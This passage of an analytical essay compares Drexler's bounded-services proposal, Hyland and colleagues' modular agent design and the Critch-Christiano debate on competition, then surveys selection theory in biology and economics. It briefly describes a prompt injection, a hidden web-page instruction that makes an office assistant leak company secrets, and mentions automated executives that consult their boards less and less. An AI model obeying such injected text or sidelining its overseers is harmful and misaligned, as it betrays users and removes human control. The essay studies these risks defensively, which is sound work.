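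Ngo also asks what will combine the services. An overseer that could assemble them for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Drexler argues in his report that coordination also breaks down into bounded tasks: asking users what they want, choosing and configuring services, supplying resources, and checking quality. Ngo anticipates this argument and suggests that the real disagreement would then be over how well a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one.

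That seems to be the crux, and logic alone cannot settle it. Alexander makes a similar point in his review. He argues that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually feel pressure to build agents, and he admits that he does not understand why Drexler disagrees. Drexler argues that services need not be less effective, because a complete set would include a service that coordinates all the others, and users could find it as well integrated as a single agent. This answers Alexander only if the coordination takes few resources.

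Ngo's last worry is that a company will have no business reason to keep its chief executive if the executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on the way another carries it out. The narrow systems may then merge into one that both decides and acts, with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They therefore disagree more about how likely companies are to set an open-ended business goal than about what such a goal would do.

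### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Drexler mostly describes a direction he thinks AI development takes naturally, while Hyland and colleagues propose to impose one. They use boundedness, which they define as a shortfall from an ideal agent, as a design tool. Engineers would deliberately limit each agent's information, computation, authority and available actions, then build capable systems out of many such agents. Unlike Drexler, Hyland and colleagues emphasize components that plan and respond to incentives, so they can borrow methods from human institutions, such as contracts, votes and reputations.

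Hyland and colleagues argue that bounded services are safer because many harms require several abilities at once. A typical example is an office assistant that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages. Someone can hide an instruction on a web page that makes the assistant send out the company's secrets. Hyland and colleagues would split the work among three agents. One reads the mail and produces restricted summaries, another handles web pages in isolation, and the third sends only text that a checking system has approved. To leak a secret, the system must pass it across a boundary where somebody can log, filter or block it.

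The division also makes checking easier, because showing that a piece of code passes its tests is simpler than showing that a general model can be trusted with everything. Hyland and colleagues accept that the division will yield less general capability for the same amount of computing, and they think the tradeoff is well worth it.

Safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, however. Hyland and colleagues express this in logical form: every component can meet its own guarantee while the system as a whole lacks the safety property people want from it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs such a case with two agents that can exchange messages. The system is unsafe if either agent asks to run a program from a forbidden set. The first agent never asks to run anything, and the second, when alone, halts on every input. Yet the pair is unsafe on some input.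 Since the first agent makes no requests, the second must make the forbidden one, and only a message from the first can have changed its behavior.

An inspector who tested the two agents separately would pass both. Hyland and colleagues therefore call for theorems that state when guarantees for the parts still hold after delegation and recombination. Until such theorems exist, they say, dividing a system into modules is an "engineering heuristic" rather than a guarantee. Adding checkers does not always solve the problem, because a checker with the same blind spot as the agent it checks will miss the same errors. They also acknowledge that groups of agents might develop system-level instrumental goals, a concern close to Drexler's worry about emergent agents.

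### The orchestrator

Systems of this kind often have an *orchestrator*, a component that divides a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. Hyland and colleagues admit that if this job requires a highly capable general agent with unrestricted access to information and tools, the system again contains a single powerful agent, one level above the services. That agent would be the equivalent of Ngo's overseer. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, using several that check each other, making the rules for assigning tasks transparent, and leaving safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems.

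It is unknown whether an orchestrator with these limits would be good enough. Hyland and colleagues themselves say that the most important open problem for such systems is to develop a theory of when many agents outperform one under the same budget. Ngo identified the competitiveness of a divided overseer as the point in dispute seven years ago, and it is still disputed.

In the courier example so far, the orchestrator has been a manager. Suppose one company replaces the manager with software that is told to increase profit. The limits on the routing agent stay the same. It still has ten minutes and then shuts down, but the software can restart it at any hour with a new target. If the software had instead been told to assign next week's tasks within a fixed budget, it too would finish and stop, and a person would have to decide what happened the week after.

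### Pressure from rival firms

Both proposals are most convincing when one designer controls the whole system, but competition between firms adds a pressure that no designer controls. Drexler mostly regards competition as helpful, because competing services expose each other's mistakes and a service that has to deliver results quickly and cheaply cannot spend time or money on activities outside its task. Hyland and colleagues likewise expect scarce data and computing to favour specialised systems. They add that the EU's AI Act may encourage narrower systems, because its heaviest obligations fall on general-purpose models.

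These are reasons to expect competition to keep some components small, but they have little bearing on what companies demand of those components, such as the couriers' falling cost targets. Drexler also argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI, but human strategists can set such targets themselves.

Drexler recognizes one harm that doesn't require a rogue agent. In *The Resource Frame*, he argues that selection favours AI systems that please people, and that this could gradually damage human judgment and agency. Social media algorithms that optimize for engagement, for example, do what their developers selected them to do and still contribute to addiction and polarization. Each recommendation could be a bounded task. This is probably the clearest case in either proposal of competition producing a bad result while every component stays within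 its limits, and it is hard to reconcile with the hope that bounded tasks will keep the whole system safe.

In the same essay, Drexler argues that people who fear powerful AI must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs remain steerable. That would be enough if one careful body chose the design for everyone. Among competing companies, a steerable design must also earn roughly as much as the alternatives, or the law must require it. In a footnote, he includes profit maximization by AI or corporate entities among the ways that goal-directed systems can arise. He thinks training, design and governance can address such risks, but a company that can choose its own training methods and designs still cannot govern its rivals.

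Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not the default, that developers have strong reasons to build a single product that covers many uses, and that laboratories are racing to do so. In response, they ask for a wider research effort. Research could make bounded systems cheaper, and if they became cheap enough, competition would start to favour them. But research would not help a courier firm whose rival earns more by giving its orchestrator an open-ended goal.

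## The case that competition dictates production but not its purpose

Suppose the rival does give its orchestrator an open-ended goal, and earns more as a result. The extra money belongs to the rival's owners. If they can still take it out and spend it on a hospital or a football club, competition has determined how parcels get delivered but not what the profits are for. Christiano argued for roughly this view in an exchange with Critch in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

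Christiano agrees with Critch that competitive pressure makes firms produce and save a great deal, and that in the limit all the machines would predictably invest as efficiently as possible. But people already produce and save under the same pressure, mostly because they want what the products and savings will eventually bring them. The pressure rewards firms for producing, but gives no extra reward to those that value production above everything else.

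A system that wanted production for its own sake would therefore have to arise some other way, and Christiano can think of two. First, someone who wants production as a means might hand the work to an AI that wants it as an end. That would be an ordinary failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. Second, a goal might arise that is spread across many firms and belongs to none of them. He thinks Critch would then need to describe that goal and explain how it comes about.

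This view can hold even if people lose their jobs. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values, even if the parents would be bad at guarding. Carlsmith expects human labour to become "wildly uncompetitive" once AI is advanced enough, but he thinks human values might still compete if they direct the machines that do the work.

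### The decision an aligned firm would get wrong

In the Production Web, automated firms end up using resources that people need to survive. Christiano asked which decision would lead an aligned firm to use its resources against its own shareholders in this way. In his view, such a firm would automate as fully as its rivals, join the same trade network and produce about as efficiently.

Christiano asked Critch to describe the choices of a single automated chief executive as its company stops benefiting people. Aligned executives might have delegated to unaligned ones by then, but that would make misalignment the cause. Or they might want to help people but have to reinvest nearly everything to survive. Christiano did not see why an executive in that position couldn't accumulate just as fast and still let the shareholders decide what to do with the result. He was also puzzled that the story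 ends with machines still getting electricity and new factories while people run out of food and oxygen, since an aligned AI would presumably work just as hard to secure the oxygen.

Critch replied that the firms fail to bargain. All the owners would prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone, and neither they nor their AI systems reach a deal. He had thought this reading of his stories was obvious, and he apologized for not writing "bargaining failure" in more places. He also mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle, and it is a real one. If the three couriers agreed to stop cutting costs at €4.00 a parcel and hold their prices, a regulator might well call them a cartel. His main illustration was a board that lets its automated executive consult it less and less, which Christiano regards as a central example of misalignment.

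Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a firm either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is nowhere near 1. (The result is about 4 parts in 10^44.) The arithmetic is correct, but its relevance depends on how many steps there are and whether anyone repairs the damage between them. After a hundred steps, the same loss per step would still leave 99 percent. Owners also tend to notice when dividends stop, and they can undo some of the drift as long as they can replace the management.

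Another commenter raised a problem that seems harder for Christiano. Firms are widely supposed to maximize the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. The couriers' shareholders may live in the city and breathe its air. If one firm adds a diesel van, its owners collect all the profit but bear only a small part of the harm from the exhaust. They could tell the firm to add the van, and a perfectly aligned firm would obey. All three firms might then add vans until every shareholder would rather have fewer.

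In this example, the harm occurs during production, before anyone has decided how to spend the proceeds, so the division between production and its purpose is too neat. Christiano says explicitly that an aligned system may fail to reach a good bargain. But he asks why an aligned executive would keep quiet about an approaching catastrophe when it could explain the situation to people and get their help in avoiding it.

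Carl Shulman, whose earlier argument about competition Christiano cites, joined the exchange and went further, arguing that a few governments could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. Governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and the great powers have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought they would be motivated enough to stop what was coming if their AI advisers told them the truth about it. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers before those powers could block it.

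Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out by accident, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. Shulman's reasoning is persuasive for a disaster that advisers can foresee and that would kill leaders along with everyone else. It is less reassuring about air pollution, which governments have tolerated for decades while fully informed about it.

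### What it costs to keep a purpose

Critch could still argue that pursuing a purpose slows growth. A lineage, meaning an owner or group together with its successors, grows more slowly if it spends some of its returns instead of reinvesting them all. Over a long enough period, the lineages that spend nothing should own nearly everything. When Christiano raised this argument on his behalf, Critch answered "Yep!". But Christiano, relying on Shulman, thinks the loss would be very small even over cosmological time.

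Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Locusts gain little by having no other use for their resources, because the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed too and start creating happy lives only after they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

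Both civilizations would send out self-replicating probes, which need engines, fuel, factories and an enormous store of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' probes would also have to carry instructions about what to do after the expansion. These might add a billionth to the data, and Shulman guesses they might slow a probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences, such as meteorite impacts and the distances between stars, would matter more.

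The argument holds only if the race ends and the instructions survive copying. In an endless universe full of unclaimed resources, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones, however small their advantage. In our universe, the expansion of space puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so selection has only a limited time to work. Shulman expects the instructions to survive copying because computers can compare duplicate copies and correct errors far more reliably than living cells can.

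The economist Robin Hanson, whose idea of a race to burn the "cosmic commons" Shulman was answering, agreed that a patient competitor could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. That seems right, but someone must decide to put the purpose in, and do so before the race starts.

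Human owners can't postpone everything in this way, since they need to eat in the meantime. A simple model shows what steady spending would cost them. Let two lineages start with equal wealth and earn the same return, r, on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests all its returns and grows at rate r. The other spends a share c on human ends and grows at rate (1 − c)r. After T years, the first has grown by a factor of exp(rT) and the second by exp((1 − c)rT). Dividing the second by the first gives

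exp(−cG), where G = rT.

G is the natural logarithm of the first lineage's total growth. If that lineage grows by a factor of 10^40 before resources run out, G is about 92. Growth on that scale would take about 3,100 years at 3 percent a year. The table shows the second lineage's final size as a share of the first's.

| Share of returns spent (c) | First grows 10-fold | First grows 10,000-fold | First grows 10^40-fold |
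|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| 5% | 89% | 63% | 1% |
| 20% | 63% | 16% | 1 part in 10^8 |
| 50% | 32% | 1% | 1 part in 10^20 |

In Christiano's own example, the average saver reinvests 99 percent and he reinvests only 95 percent. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, but the model gives a fall of a little under a third. He thinks it would take little spending to keep people safe and at their present standard of living, and he told Critch that the pressures in his stories were "too weak to do anything before the end of time", unless alignment turned out to be hard.

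In the table, his claim holds for a c of about 1 percent but fails badly at 20 percent, at least over the longest horizon. Even then, a lineage with a small share need not be poor. In the bottom right-hand cell, the lineage that spends half its returns still ends up 10^20 times as rich as it began, though its wealth is tiny beside its neighbour's. That gap hurts it only if the neighbour can outbid it for something scarce or take what it owns.

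The model is illustrative and excludes most of these dangers by assuming that the lineages start equal, c never changes, property is secure and nobody goes to war. It also leaves out taxes, which Christiano says typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the amounts at stake here. He expects competition to cause harm mainly through a space race without secure property rights, or through war between blocs that save at different rates. If so, he says, people should be discussing the treaties that would prevent those wars, and the differences between Critch's stories matter much less. Critch agreed that such a war was a concern.

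No one knows how secure property would be in space. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people tell him that defenders would have the advantage. One reader who replied to him put the chance of this at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locust-like competitors entirely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The same reader noted that a small group might be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would destroy everything no matter who owned most of the universe.

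### Why Critch expects the cost to come early

Critch agrees that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he worries about the early years of advanced AI, when several powers are competing and a lead of a few months might decide who sets the terms. He describes two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares about little besides efficient business develops within A. It makes A more productive, for example through fully automated companies, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture. B lets a similar one develop to keep up, and each step in this process is too small to alarm a regulator.

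Christiano asked why the subculture of people who want power for its own sake would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy or invest in the power-seekers, which spreads their methods. But Christiano pointed out that this presupposes the power-seekers were already ahead.

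Critch then appealed to Wei Dai's idea that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed ones because they coordinate better. He suggested that the parts of each culture that maximize production would cooperate so well with one another that they would overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers were to cooperate in this way, the American firms would have to share their methods freely with the Chinese ones. Any that did so would earn less than American firms that charged for their methods, so competition would select against the behaviour Critch's argument requires. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but firms that serve their owners would make that deal too, so Christiano has the stronger argument on this point.

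But Critch's position doesn't have to depend on that idea. In the model, c can stand for anything that reduces growth, and Critch expects coordination to reduce it a lot by default. It takes time to consult the people affected, check that a plan is acceptable to them and reach agreements with rivals. If this halved a firm's growth rate while its competitors grew 10,000-fold, the firm would end up with 1 percent of their size. Giving 1 percent of its returns to people in need would have left it with 91 percent. Christiano is mostly estimating how much growth a firm loses by providing for people, while Critch is concerned with the growth lost by consulting them during the race.

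Limits on AI agents are the second kind of cost. Suppose a firm spends €4.00 to deliver a parcel and charges €4.20, and making the routing agent wait for a manager to assign its next task adds four cents to the cost. That is only 1 percent of the cost but 20 percent of the profit, so if the firm funds its growth from profits, c is 20 percent. Stronger competition narrows the margin, so the same four cents takes a larger share of it. A monopolist that charged €6.00 would lose only 2 percent of its profit.

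Owners who give up the limit to save the four cents may still control the proceeds, but they will have lost some control over how the firm earns them. The diesel vans and the oxygen are examples of that loss. Shulman's Eudaimonians could wait until the end because nothing they cared about was in the path of the expansion, whereas people live where the production takes place.

Carlsmith argues that when competition makes everyone worse off, as in an arms race, all the parties have a reason to want a deal. But some competitors may have an advantage because of what they value, and then there may be no deal to offer them. Burning whole galaxies for a 1 percent gain in speed would be a waste by anyone else's standards, but not by those of a true "locust", a civilization that has no other use for them. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not separate the two cases enough. He is fairly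 hopeful about deals and much less so about locusts. He thinks people might have to prevent locusts from arising or growing, despite the danger of giving anyone that much control.

He also lists more ordinary disadvantages. A decent competitor may refuse to lie, may have fragile human bodies to protect, or may stop to think while a careless one pushes ahead. Christiano's argument is strongest when the rival does nothing a decent firm would refuse to do. The couriers can copy a rival's routing software and still spend the profits as they planned. But if the rival is cheaper because its vans ignore speed limits, the couriers can copy it only by giving up something they value.

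Christiano's view would gain support if heavily automated firms kept paying their owners whenever asked, and if those that spent a few percent of their returns on people fell behind only as slowly as the table implies. Critch's would gain support if firms that kept people involved in decisions lost half their market within a few years, or if the amount owners could withdraw kept shrinking while output grew. The couriers could run a small test themselves. One depot would let its routing agent restart all night, and another would make its agent wait for the manager. After a few months, they could compare the difference in cost per parcel with the profit per parcel.

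## What selection maximizes in theory

Critch and Christiano both reason about which firms will grow and which will shrink, but they reach opposite conclusions. Biologists and economists have used similar selection arguments for most of a century, biologists to explain why organisms look designed and economists to justify treating firms as profit maximizers. Both groups were looking for *as-if maximization*, behaviour that one can predict by assuming a maximizer even though none is present. It occurs under narrower conditions than the early arguments suggested.

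### Fixed growth rates

The two lineages that reinvested different shares of their returns were already a case of selection, and about the simplest there is, because each grew at a fixed rate whatever the other did. The general version allows any number of types. Suppose that type i is a pricing policy, that the number of vans working under it grows at the rate fᵢ, and that pᵢ is its share of all the vans. Biologists call fᵢ the type's *fitness*. Write f̄ for the average growth rate, weighted by the shares. Then the shares change according to the *replicator equation*:

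dpᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − f̄) pᵢ

A policy gains share if its vans multiply faster than the average rate, f̄, and loses share if they multiply more slowly. This happens whether or not anyone in the market knows f̄.

If the growth rates are fixed, the average can change only because the shares do. Substituting the replicator equation gives

df̄/dt = Σ fᵢ (dpᵢ/dt) = Σ fᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) pᵢ = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² pᵢ

The last step subtracts Σ f̄ (fᵢ − f̄) pᵢ, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The expression on the right is the variance of the growth rates, so average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. The geneticist Ronald Fisher published a version of this in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection".

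Suppose half the vans in a region belong to firms growing at 10 percent a year and half to firms growing at 2 percent. The average is 6 percent, each group is 4 points away from it, and the variance is 0.04², or 0.0016. The average growth rate therefore rises by 0.16 of a percentage point a year, although no firm is trying to raise it. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that when growth is counted in whole years instead of continuously, the gain is the variance divided by the average growth factor. In this example, that gain is 0.15 of a point. After 29 years the faster firms have ten times as many vans as the slower ones. The average has reached 9.3 percent, but it now rises by only about 0.05 of a point a year.

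*Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) pairs this theorem with the biologist Sewall Wright's picture of a population climbing a surface whose height is its mean fitness. Together they make selection look like maximization, which is a fair description when growth rates are fixed. Selection then pushes in a consistent direction. But it ends when the fittest type has taken over and the variance has fallen to zero, as *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) notes. In the example, that happens at 10 percent. Selection from a fixed list can go no further than the best item on it. Bacteria escape this limit because mutation keeps adding new variants.

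### When success depends on what others do

A courier's growth usually depends on its rivals' prices, so fᵢ is not fixed. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, lets each type's fitness depend on the numbers of every type. The change in average fitness then has two parts:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ (dfᵢ/dt)

The first part is Fisher's. The second is the effect of changes in each type's fitness as the population around it changes, and it is zero only in special cases, such as constant fitness. It can easily be negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

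A hypothetical prisoner's dilemma among courier firms shows this happening. Many firms meet in random pairs, and each pair serves one town for a season. Each firm either holds its price or undercuts the other. Each earns 3 if both hold and 1 if both undercut. If only one undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Firms grow in proportion to what they earn.

Let x be the share of firms that hold. A holder meets another holder with probability x, so it earns 3x on average. An undercutter earns 5x + (1 − x), which is 1 + 4x. The undercutter therefore earns 1 + x more than the holder in every possible population. The average payoff over all firms is x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x), or 1 + 3x − x².

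| Share that hold | A holder earns | An undercutter earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x²), which is negative for every mixture of the two types, so the share of holders, x, keeps falling. The average payoff falls with it, from 2.89 to 1. At the start, when 90 percent hold, the variance in payoffs is 0.325, and Fisher's term raises the average at that rate. But as holders disappear, both types have fewer of them to trade beside and earn less. This second term is −0.530, so the average falls at a rate of 0.205.

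*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) explains that Fisher meant the rate of increase measured against the population's initial state, held fixed. His theorem holds on that reading, but it no longer implies that anything improves. Baez proves that Σ (dpᵢ/dt)²/pᵢ, the square of a standard measure of how fast a mixture is changing, equals the variance in fitness whether or not fitness depends on the other types. The variance therefore measures how fast selection is changing the mix of firms, but not whether the firms end up better off.

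Selection here favors relative advantage, meaning a higher payoff than the other firms get now, even when that shrinks the total. Customers in those towns still benefit, because their deliveries get cheaper. But if "holding" meant keeping to the speed limit in residential streets, the firms' payoffs would be the same and residents would lose along with the firms.

Selection also doesn't always push in a single direction when a firm's profit depends on what other firms do. If evening delivery pays well when few firms offer it and badly when many do, the share of firms offering it settles at the point where both kinds of firm earn the same. In other cases, the shares cycle. Some markets with a few sellers do have one quantity that rises whenever any seller makes a profitable move, but game theorists have to check for this case by case.

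In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about goals in evolution. They may treat an organism as the agent, as when they say that a bird sings to attract a mate, or they may treat selection itself as the agent, a Mother Nature who picks the best design available. Okasha thinks the first can be justified if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to one overall goal. The second is much harder to justify because it requires selection to carry the population to the best available result, which selection often fails to do.

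The undercutting couriers fail Okasha's second standard badly, because an agent who cared about average payoff would never have moved a population from 90 percent holders to none. Yet the market is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. It ends at universal undercutting from almost any starting point, and if someone persuades a few firms to hold again, they lose ground and the market returns to that state. A system can therefore meet Flint's definition without having a goal that could be described as the good of the whole.

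### How economists used the argument

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profit, though few managers could calculate how to do it. Armen Alchian defended this assumption in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, although none of them planned their route. Similarly, the firms that survive in a market are those that make positive profits, whether through foresight or luck.

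Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm whose behaviour happens to match informed maximization will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources. He concluded that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximize expected returns. Dutta and Radner (1999) point out in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that Alchian had been more careful. He held that survival requires only relative superiority, which a firm can have while earning much less than it could.

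Sidney Winter raised objections from the 1960s onward that apply to any argument of this kind. Selection can preserve a policy only if the firm sticks to it. If a manager sets a profitable price by guesswork this year and guesses again next year, the firm has no policy that could spread. Profitable firms must also expand, and some owners would rather spend the profits on themselves. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes a less obvious objection from Winter's later work with Richard Nelson: the ranking of decision rules by profit may depend on market conditions. For example, the evening couriers' policy is the most profitable one only until it spreads.

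The economist Tjalling Koopmans concluded from this, rightly it seems, that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should model the selection instead of assuming the maximization it produces in certain circumstances.

Some regularities that economists credit to maximizing need neither maximizers nor selection. One is that people buy less when the price rises. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) recounts that Becker's 1962 model produced this result even with consumers who chose partly at random. Suppose a thousand shops each have €60 and pick at random how much of it to spend on parcels. At €6 a parcel, each shop can afford up to ten, so they buy about five on average. At €12, each can afford at most five, and the average drops to about two and a half.

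### Traders that bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder applied Becker's idea to a working market. According to Sunder (2022), *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, the work grew out of a course he taught at Carnegie Mellon after the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on trading by computers. Students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They found this difficult and wanted a program of his to compete against. He and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A market of twelve copies of it did about as well as the students had, and the two spent months looking for an error.

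*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports an experiment with twelve traders in each market, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer privately knew what each unit was worth to them, and each seller what each unit would cost. Anyone could call out a price at any time, and a trade took place as soon as a bid equaled or exceeded an offer, at whichever of the two prices had come first. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and, in others, programs that picked whole numbers between 1 and 200 at random and neither learned nor remembered anything. One version of the program could name any of these prices, while a constrained version could not bid more than a unit was worth to it or offer to sell below cost.

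Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest total gain possible. They repeated the comparison in five markets with different supply and demand. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces their figures.

| Market | Constrained random bidders | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
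| 3 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The unconstrained programs did worse, and their prices did not tend to settle. So one simple constraint accounted for most of the difference between these random programs and a group of business students.

It works because the constraint sorts traders by value and cost. A buyer who values a unit at 150 bids at random up to 150, while one who values it at 50 bids at random up to 50. If both bid once, the first outbids the second five times in six. Low-cost sellers beat high-cost ones in the same way. Units therefore tend to pass from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers who value them most, as efficiency requires, even though none of the programs is designed to achieve this.

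Gode and Sunder called the constraint a budget limit and attributed the result to the rules of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this, and their argument is stronger. The constraint makes traders refuse any trade that would lose them money, which is rational behaviour that the programmers put into them. A real budget only stops you from spending money you don't have, so if you brought €100, you could still pay €80 for something worth €50 to you. No auctioneer could enforce the stricter rule, because auctioneers don't know what the goods are worth to each buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices converge. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people, and the programs learned nothing from one period to the next. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not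 Enough*, add that even the average price can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are lopsided.

Efficiency also depends on the market's rules, including one that Gode and Sunder treated as a simplification. In their auction, every trade cancelled all standing bids and offers, so everyone had to name a new price. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, reran the experiment with 200 random traders. Mean efficiency was 91 percent when each trade cancelled the standing bids and offers. It fell to 50 percent when they stayed in place and each trader had only one chance to name a price, so random traders evidently need many attempts to trade efficiently.

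Very limited agents can form a market that finds nearly the best allocation if they follow a rule against losses and have repeated chances to trade. A courier company could give its pricing agent the same rule, "never quote below cost", as a safety limit. Limits on each agent may therefore make the market a better optimizer. One reassuring feature of this experiment is that the optimization has a ceiling. Once the units have reached the people who value them most, efficiency is 100 percent and no further gains are possible. Gode and Sunder's traders also cannot go out of business or copy one another, so there is no selection among them from one period to the next.

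### Do markets select profit maximizers?

Friedman's claim can be proved or disproved once someone specifies how firms get their money. Blume and Easley first modeled an economy without lending. Each firm has one owner, who sells this period's output, consumes part of the revenue and uses the rest to buy inputs for the next period. Their result is close to what Friedman had in mind. If two owners are equally patient, and one runs a profit-maximizing firm that keeps earning a clearly higher return, the other firm's share of capital shrinks toward zero.

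The condition about patience matters because a firm's capital is multiplied each round by its return times the share of revenue that the owner reinvests. Suppose an efficient courier turns €1.00 of inputs into €1.10 of revenue and its owner reinvests 90 percent. Its capital shrinks by 1 percent a round. A less efficient rival turns €1.00 into €1.05, but its owner reinvests 96 percent, so its capital grows by 0.8 percent a round. After a hundred rounds, the efficient firm's size relative to its rival is about a sixth of what it was at the start. Critch's concern about owners who spend their returns also arises in this different model, where a less efficient firm can outgrow a more efficient one if its owner reinvests more.

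Even equal patience does not guarantee an efficient market. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms make two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Two firms specialize, one in each good, and together they could outproduce the other two, which make more of a mixture. But a specialist that has a good year expands, floods the market and brings down its own price. The next year the other specialist does the same. If people are strict enough about the proportions, these swings ruin both specialists. A firm that gains 50 percent one year and loses 50 percent the next has only 75 percent of its capital left. The two inefficient firms survive, probably because a firm making some of each good loses less when one price collapses. A newcomer with one of the better techniques loses its money even if it starts with a third of the market's capital. If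 the two specialists merged, they would drive out the inefficient pair, so competition itself can keep a market from the efficient outcome.

Adding investors does not guarantee that selection favors firms that maximize profit. If investors all foresee returns correctly, they never put money into a badly run firm, so selection has nothing to remove. If they disagree, those who are wrong do not necessarily go broke. Blume and Easley construct cases in which the mistaken investors grow wealthier and keep financing firms that do not maximize profit.

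Dutta and Radner proved the more surprising result that a profit-maximizing firm fails with probability one, and that the expected time until it fails is finite. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money, earns an uncertain income and decides how much to pay out. The firm fails when its capital runs out. Its profit is the expected value of all its future payouts, with later ones counting for less. Since extra capital earns less and less, a euro above some level is worth more to the owners if it is paid out than if it stays in the firm. A profit-maximizing entrepreneur pays out everything above that level. The firm's capital then never rises past it, and a long run of losses eventually wipes the firm out.

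More cautious firms can last forever. If a firm's income averages m a year with variance s, and it pays out a steady amount w that is less than m, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is its starting capital. Take a courier that earns €100,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of €200,000, and pays out €60,000. With €200,000 in reserve it has a 33 percent chance of surviving forever. With €1 million it has an 86 percent chance. If every generation of new firms includes some of this sort, then after a long enough time practically none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers.

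The result holds only if firms can go bankrupt, their income is uncertain, and competitors cannot copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If competitors could do so, investors would fund only profit maximizers. Any delay in copying breaks Friedman's argument. Software that let the couriers copy one another within a week would therefore not restore it, although it would leave firms less room to depart from maximum profit. The model also leaves out hostile takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard cash. Dutta and Radner's theorem concerns the very long run, so a profit maximizer that eventually fails may still survive for many decades.

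The two pairs of economists seem to contradict each other because they use "profit" for different things. Blume and Easley's successful firm maximizes the return on money that stays in the business, while Dutta and Radner's doomed firm maximizes what it pays out. Both models favour firms that keep their capital and invest it. Selection acts directly on growth and survival, and profit matters only so far as it contributes to them. Bostrom also lists accumulating resources and staying in existence as instrumental goals. Here these goals spread through a population because firms that lack them disappear, without any agent having reasoned its way to them.

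This counts against Christiano's view, but less than it seems to. In his view, owners control the purpose of production because they can take out the proceeds, and the firms that vanish in Dutta and Radner's model are the ones that pay out as much as they can. But the surviving firms also pay their owners every year, indefinitely, and need only pay out less than they earn.

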